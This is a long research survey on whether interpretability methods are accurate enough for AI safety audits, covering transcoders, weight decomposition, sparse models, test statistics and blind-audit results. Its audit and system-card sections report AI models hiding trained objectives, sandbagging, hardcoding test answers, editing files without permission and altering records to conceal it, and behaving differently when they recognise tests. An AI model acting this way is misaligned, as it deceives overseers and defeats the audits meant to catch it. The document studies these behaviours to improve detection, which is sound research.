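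*Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, demonstrates this kind of rewriting in a toy model and gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in language models. Ameisen and colleagues describe another possible case. Features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers when each layer had its own transcoder, but not when they used a cross-layer transcoder.

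They therefore tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. A feature's influence in the graph predicted its effect on other features fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But when they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the effects diverged over the layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised error of about 0.4. The error in the size of the effects then grew sharply with depth, and larger dictionaries did worse. The exact match on the unmodified prompt is therefore weak evidence that the graph would predict the effect of an intervention.

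### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights, rather than its activations, into parts that add up to the original network. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* gave each part a value for every weight in the model, so splitting a model with 10^12 weights into 10,000 parts would require 10^16 numbers. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced this by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces. Each piece reads one direction in the activations and writes to another, so a piece of a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix needs only 20,000 numbers.

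Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a complete small language model. They write each weight matrix as

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ,

where U_c and V_c are the two directions of piece c and Δ is whatever the pieces leave over. A second network estimates each piece's importance g for every token, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a number m between g and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 may be partly or wholly removed. The model's predictions should barely change whichever permitted values of m one chooses.

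The training loss adds five weighted terms:

- the change in predictions when the values of m are random
- the change when a search picks the most damaging permitted values of m
- a penalty on total importance, so that few pieces are necessary on any token
- an extra penalty on pieces that are important on many tokens
- a penalty on the size of Δ.

In the payment network, removing any combination of the weights into and out of neuron B doesn't affect the approval of an ordinary payment. The same is true of neuron A's weights when a payment has only the secret code. An ideal decomposition would therefore separate the two mechanisms. But if the training examples never contain the code, nothing in training favors giving B's weights separate pieces. The method could leave them in Δ or mix them with others. The equation would still account for every weight, but the auditor couldn't inspect B's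 mechanism as a separate part.

The language model had four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the tables that convert words to and from activations. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these remained in use, and an average token needed 205. Based on the matrix sizes, the pieces contain between 60 and 150 million numbers, two to five times as many as the weights they describe. The importance network adds to this total, and training has to run the model repeatedly to find damaging values of m.

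The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71, where lower is better. The results depend on which pieces remain:

| Pieces kept, without Δ | Loss | Original model's training needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The small differences in loss are misleading because most of training goes into small improvements. With only the pieces it supposedly needs, the model predicts about as well as it did 12% of the way through training. That is still competitive with a GPT-4 result cited by Bushnaq and colleagues, where the figure was 10% after an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced one layer's activations.

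The search for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces reveals a larger weakness. After 20 search steps, the predictions had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model's, and after 160 steps it was 25, so removing the wrong combination can destroy the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable, but an auditor can't treat low importance as proof that a piece never matters.

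Unlike attribution graphs, the method also explains attention. Bushnaq and colleagues found pieces that span several heads and together make the model attend to the previous word. Their method also used fewer active parts than transcoders for the same prediction loss when each was trained in its usual way. When the training objectives were matched, it was no longer clearly better, but its results depended less on the evaluation objective than the transcoders' did.

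In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed weight matrices in Qwen-3-8B, a model more than a hundred times as large. They tie each piece of a matrix to the activation features it reads or writes, and train the pieces to reproduce that matrix's local effect, which avoids optimising all of them through the model's final output. They used this method to recover mechanisms for the indirect object task. But a good local match doesn't guarantee that errors stay small when many matrices are rewritten at once.

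### Training a model with few connections

Developers can train a model in which most weights are zero, instead of untangling a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small models that predict Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually reduced how many weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

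They then looked for small circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. They used a gradient-based search to choose which neurons and channels to keep, and fixed the others at their average activations. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of an ordinary model of similar ability. The search does not prove that these circuits are the smallest possible.

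The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. Together, the main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so a person could inspect every connection.

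A circuit that counts nested brackets was harder to isolate. Its core used only six channels, but these had 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the parts the researchers left out of their description added another 1,217. The researchers still understood the core well enough to predict a failure. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did fail this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

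Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. At that rate, a three-month training run would take 25 to 250 years on the same hardware. Gao and colleagues conclude that it will be infeasible to use this method to train interpretable frontier models or to explain existing ones completely.

One proposal is to train a sparse model alongside an existing one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In an early test, researchers changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the existing model, which became much more likely to use the other type. Covering only a narrow subject, such as deception or refusals, would reduce the compute needed. But the auditor would be studying the sparse model, and would have to show that the existing model works the same way.

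Later work has made sparse models easier to read but not much larger. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of these models' nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many perceptron neurons can be active instead of how many weights are nonzero, and finds that making the model moderately wider can offset the resulting loss in ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, still calls it challenging to keep weight-sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

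### Comparing the routes

The error figures in the table use different measures, so they show what each route loses but don't rank the routes.

| Route | Largest model | Compute or storage | Loss of accuracy | What holds exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, one layer | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion parameters | 33 TB of activations, collected in 6 hours on 80 GPUs | GPT-4 with one layer replaced: matches 10% of training | Nothing |
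| Autoencoders, all layers | Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 22.5 PB of activations for the first Gemma Scope | Varies by layer and number of active features | Nothing |
| Cross-layer transcoder and graph | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size unpublished | About 3,800 GPU-hours estimated for a 9-billion-parameter model | 21.7% reconstruction error | The output on the traced prompt, with error terms |
| Weight pieces, whole model | 67 million | 60 to 150 million numbers for 28 million weights | Matches 12% of training | The pieces and remainder add up to the weights |
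| Weight pieces, local objective | Qwen-3-8B, 8 billion | Trains on one matrix's local effect | Depends on the matrix | Nothing about the final output |
| Sparse training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an ordinary model | No rewriting error, but less ability for the same compute | The connections are the model's own |

None of these properties guarantees how a simplified description will behave on new prompts. The certificates from Ladner and Althoff described earlier do bound an autoencoder's error, but only near chosen sentences and one layer at a time.

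### Storage and compute at frontier scale

Rewriting all of Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 93 layers and a width of 7,168, would take an estimated 4 petabytes of storage for activations from 3 billion tokens. Recording one list of activations per layer produces 93 × 7,168 = 666,624 numbers per token, or 1.33 megabytes at two bytes each. The same calculation for a single layer of Kimi K2, which has the same width, gives 43 terabytes, consistent with Goodfire's 33 terabytes after compression.

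Training a cross-layer transcoder requires the input and output of every perceptron block. Anthropic trained its largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 16 billion tokens. Storing the activations for that many tokens from Kimi K3 would take 43 petabytes, which is less than the figure for Gemma Scope 2. An auditor could instead run the model while training the transcoder and discard the activations after use, but Ameisen and colleagues found significantly worse results without shuffling tokens from different texts.

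The dictionaries differ much more in size. Most of Qwen-Scope's have a feature count 16 times the model's width. At that ratio, autoencoders for all 93 layers of Kimi K3 would have about 153 billion parameters, or about 5% of the model's own count. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training them on 3 billion tokens would take one AI chip 32 days at its peak rate.

In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature has one list of 7,168 numbers for reading and another list of the same length for each layer it writes to. If the features are spread evenly across layers, the average feature writes to 47 layers, so it needs 48 lists, or 48 × 7,168 = 344,064 numbers. With 30 million features, the number used for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder would have about 10 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as Kimi K3, and take up 21 terabytes.

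Training it on 16 billion tokens would take about 10^24 operations, which is 31 years on one chip or 28 hours on ten thousand. The same formula comes within 6% of the compute that Ameisen and colleagues estimate for two Gemma 2 models. McDougall and colleagues use fewer operations by skipping inactive features, but the parameters still take up the same space.

A frontier developer could afford this, but 30 million features would probably be too few, since that many left an error of 21.7% even in Claude 3.5 Haiku. With ten times as many features, the transcoder would have 100 trillion parameters.

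Someone would then have to work out what the features mean. At one minute each, 30 million features would take a person 57 years without a break, so researchers use language models to write and test descriptions. Mistakes are easy to make even on simple subjects. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled arithmetic features from example texts, they thought one feature responded to any sum ending in 5, when it responded only to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. They could correct the label by testing all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but nobody can list every case for a feature about harmful requests.

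## How much fidelity does a safety audit need?

Fidelity scores for circuits and rewritten models are usually averages over a set of prompts. An average can be almost perfect while the decomposition misses the one behaviour an auditor is looking for, so no single score is good enough for every audit.

### Rare behaviour barely moves an average

Suppose an audit scores a decomposition from 0 to 1 on each prompt by how closely it matches the model, and the model misbehaves on one prompt in a million. A decomposition that fails completely on that prompt and matches the model perfectly on all the others has an average score of 0.999999. But in a service that handles ten million prompts a day, the model would misbehave about ten times a day.

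Some measures, such as KL divergence, have no upper limit, so one prompt with a very large error can raise the average a lot. The average reveals the error only if the test set contains that prompt, and 10,000 random prompts have about a 1% chance of including one that occurs once in a million. Reporting the worst score as well as the average doesn't help if the prompt is missing from the test set.

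### What a clean test run proves

If a decomposition disagrees with the model on a fraction p of prompts, the chance of seeing no disagreement in N random tests is (1 − p)^N. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. An auditor who sees no disagreement can therefore say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is at most about 3/N.

For N = 10,000, the limit is 0.03%, or one prompt in 3,333. At ten million prompts a day, that allows 3,000 disagreements a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million tests. At 1,000 tokens per test, running a model with 10^12 weights on all of them takes one AI chip about 35 days at its peak rate, plus the time to run the decomposition. A limit of one in a billion would take 95 years on one chip, or three and a half days on ten thousand chips.

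The 3/N figure is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback compare it with Bayesian methods in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Bayesian methods start from a prior, which is a judgement of how likely each possible rate is, and update it with the test results. The paper warns that even priors meant to express no knowledge can give conflicting results. After 10,000 clean tests, a uniform prior gives an expected rate of about one in 10,000, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about one in 20,000. The paper favours priors that contain real information, which for an auditor might be how often similar models turned out to have hidden behaviours.

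The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the prompts that matter. Someone who planted a secret code can use it at will, so its frequency in ordinary traffic is a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

When a behaviour is visible in a model's answers, checking a decomposition against the model on random inputs gives an auditor no reason to use the decomposition. Suppose someone proves that a circuit never approves a fraudulent payment, and the circuit agrees with the full model on 10,000 random payments. The model then approves fraud on at most about 0.03% of payments, but testing the model alone on 10,000 random payments and finding no approved fraud would have given the same limit. A decomposition can improve on this if it comes with a proof about untested inputs, or if the behaviour doesn't show in the answers, as with sandbagging.

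A model could also misbehave at random instead of in response to a trigger. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published report on the model's tests, describes how a model could take a harmful action so rarely that it would probably never appear in testing but would appear a few times in a large deployment. At a rate of one in a million, 100,000 test runs have about a 10% chance of showing the action, while 100 million uses after release would produce it about 100 times. Anthropic tested whether the model could control how often it acts by asking it to do something harmless at a set rate, such as naming a variable "foo" in a coding task, and sampling its answers many times.

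### Following a lead and ruling something out

A decomposition that is only partly right can still give an auditor leads. The auditor tests each lead on the full model, so a wrong one wastes only the time spent testing it.

But wrong leads can be very common. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues report that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. If an auditor checks 30 million features with a test that gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time, about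 30,000 will pass by chance. The auditor can roughly estimate how many leads to expect from noise alone by running the same analysis on a randomised network.

To rule out a behaviour, an auditor has to account for whatever the method doesn't cover, such as inputs outside a certified region, activations that a feature dictionary doesn't explain, or a mechanism too small for weight sampling to catch. A high average fidelity score doesn't make a deliberately hidden behaviour unlikely.

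### Blind audits

The most direct way to test whether a method is good enough is to hide something in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered it. Another auditing game in 2025 used models that sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed. Auditors with black-box access, who could see only inputs and outputs, could not reliably identify those models, and neither could simple methods that read the models' internals.

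Four teams are too few for a comparison of tools, and people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They started with Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising only the work of Anthropic researchers. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained every copy not to confess, either with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which taught it to imitate evasive answers, or with KTO, which also penalised confessions. The 14 behaviours and four combinations of training methods gave 56 models.

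The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. It audited each model 16 times with each tool. Ten guesses is generous, since an auditor would have to check each one before accusing a developer.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were black-box, and each used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. One gave the audited model raw text to continue without the usual chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another asked the model to write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third supplied the first words of its answer (51.6%). When the agent had to write these prompts itself, none of the three techniques beat plain chat.

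White-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, helped less and sometimes did harm:

| Behaviour learned from | Training against confession | White-box average, compared with chat alone | Raw text with varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 6.7 points higher | 86.6% success |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower | 82.6% success |
| Conversations | SFT | About the same | Modest gain |
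| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points lower | At most 2.1 points above chat |

Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall but helped in particular cases. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On the easiest version, the agent discovered this in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight with an autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

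The agent often failed even when it had the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competition problems, but the agent then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Another tool added a direction to models' activations to make them more honest, but the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The success rate with this tool was only 22.3%. A more capable auditor might have made better use of both tools.

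Newer tools may also do better. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of a language model explains an activation in ordinary text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the explanation has to contain information about the activation.

Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd behaviors, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The auditor had to name the motivation, not just the behaviors. In earlier experiments, interpretability tools had helped by leading auditors to the training data responsible, so this time Anthropic withheld that data. Auditors succeeded only 12 to 15% of the time with the new method, compared with less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

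An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a problem had there been one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 15% of such objectives, finding nothing lowers the chance from 10% to 8.6%. If it detects 86.6%, the best rate in the table, the chance falls to 1.5%. Auditors don't know which detection rate applies to a new model. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their models went through narrow fine-tuning, which may make them easier to audit than models whose faults emerged more diffusely during training.

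### Internal analysis in system cards

Internal analysis changed a conclusion about Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model first scored 0% for misaligned behaviour, partly because it recognised the tests (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). When Anthropic's researchers steered its activations to suppress this recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8% (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Steering puts a model in an unusual state, so 8% is not an estimate of how often it would misbehave in real use. But the result was enough to show that the 0% score was unreliable, and the researchers did not need to identify a circuit or describe the whole model to get it.

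In 2026, internal analysis of Mythos Preview helped explain incidents that researchers had already noticed. According to the newsletter *Agentic AI*, early versions broke rules and then tried to hide it in under 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. In one case, the model edited files without permission and altered the record of changes to hide the edits, while features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active. Anthropic reported something similar for the later Mythos 5, whose internals indicated that it was aware its reckless actions were transgressive. Such findings help in choosing a remedy, because a model that already represents an action as forbidden may not need clearer rules.

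Before anyone at Anthropic could use Mythos Preview as an agent, a team had 24 hours to look for alignment problems, including with interpretability tools. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card, reports that the team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals but missed the most concerning behaviours, which is unsurprising given how rare they were. If a behaviour occurs in one in 100,000 interactions, a team would need to examine about 300,000 random interactions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

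Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. In a test of whether a model would take destructive actions while coding, the autoencoders' explanations suggested 16% of the time that the model suspected it was being tested, though it never said so. On a standard coding benchmark, the figure was 26% of problems. In real conversations it was under 1%, which suggests false alarms are rare on ordinary text. But the explanations can be wrong, and some describe phrases that were not in the conversation. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

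The effect of test awareness on Claude Mythos 5.2 remains uncertain. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the transcripts of Anthropic's automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice. The score was 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

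The missing estimate could make a small or a large difference. Suppose the model misbehaved in 1% of all transcripts and never in the 43% where it treated the situation as a test. Its rate in the rest would be about 1.8%. If those transcripts resemble real use, the correction is modest. But if the model treated mainly the most dangerous scenarios as tests, the audit would contain almost no evidence about how it behaves in them. Repeating the audit with steering against test awareness, as was done for Sonnet 4.5, could help distinguish these cases.

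### Complete or partial understanding

Researchers disagree about whether to keep pursuing near-complete reverse engineering or to build partial tools and judge them by their usefulness. The case for completeness is that a full account could reveal problems nobody thought to test for, including ones that have not yet occurred. Partial tools mostly help with questions an auditor already knows to ask.

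The best recent evidence that near-complete understanding may be possible comes from the company Goodfire. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers believe. Many neurons can have positive or negative activations, and each side is called a "neuron pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and only 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

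The essay also disputes the standard examples of superposition. In InceptionV1, an early image classifier, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them were. Cammarata attributes much of the remaining untidiness to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so its jobs look unrelated to someone who hasn't seen how they developed.

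*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, presents neurons as sparse, predictable and concisely describable. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. The reply praises the work but points out that nobody knows whether the techniques apply to laboratories' non-public architectures.

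If these results hold up, auditors could study a model's own neurons and avoid the errors of a separate dictionary. That would make problems much easier to find, but it would not be enough to rule them out. In a model with ten million neurons, 2 to 4% is 200,000 to 400,000 neurons. Cammarata says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts. The appendix to the companion paper includes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and a harmful behaviour could depend on a rare mode like this. Auditors would also need to know what millions of neurons do together, as well as what each one responds to.

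*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind shifted over 2025 from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress with experiments. Their motivating example is the steering of Sonnet 4.5, where a simple method was more useful than complex ones. Critics reply that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that it is hard to predict which basic research will be useful.

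*AuditBench* supports judging audit tools by their usefulness, but its results are unwelcome for both camps of interpretability researchers because varied prompts were usually more useful than tools that read activations. The case for examining a model's internals is stronger when its outputs are uninformative, as they were when Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, that Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted its focus over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models reason and generalise.

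One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that real incidents need to be investigated, including cyberattacks by AI models on people and systems. These investigations often depend on which factors drove a model's decision, and researchers can study that for one incident without decomposing the whole model.

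Lindsey's reasons mostly concern urgency, so the change is weak evidence about whether complete decomposition is possible. It is better evidence that a leading laboratory doesn't expect to need one for its most pressing safety work. Many researchers were still working on reverse engineering in 2025. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers under *Reverse engineering*, compared with 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability.

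Partial tools have a better record in actual audits so far, and nobody has decomposed a frontier model completely enough to rule out a behaviour. The table lists what a decomposition would need to answer different audit questions.

| Audit question | Inputs to cover | Fidelity needed | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should we test next? | A few examples | Low; a rough or partly wrong description can help | Try the lead on the full model |
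| What caused this answer? | One prompt and close variants | The named parts must have the predicted effects in the full model | Patch or steer those parts |
| Does removing these parts disable the behaviour? | Many varied prompts that call for it | High for interventions, including any backup mechanisms | Remove the parts, use new prompts and try to retrain the behaviour |
| Did test awareness affect the results? | Test transcripts and ordinary use | Known rates of misses and false alarms | Steer against awareness and compare behaviour |
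| Does the decomposition match on all but one in 10,000 ordinary prompts? | A random sample of real use | No disagreement in about 30,000 tests | Compare answers directly |
| Does it match on all but one in a million? | A random sample of real use | No disagreement in about three million tests | Compare answers directly |
| Is the behaviour absent on every input? | All permitted inputs | A proven limit on the worst error, with nothing left out | A formal proof |
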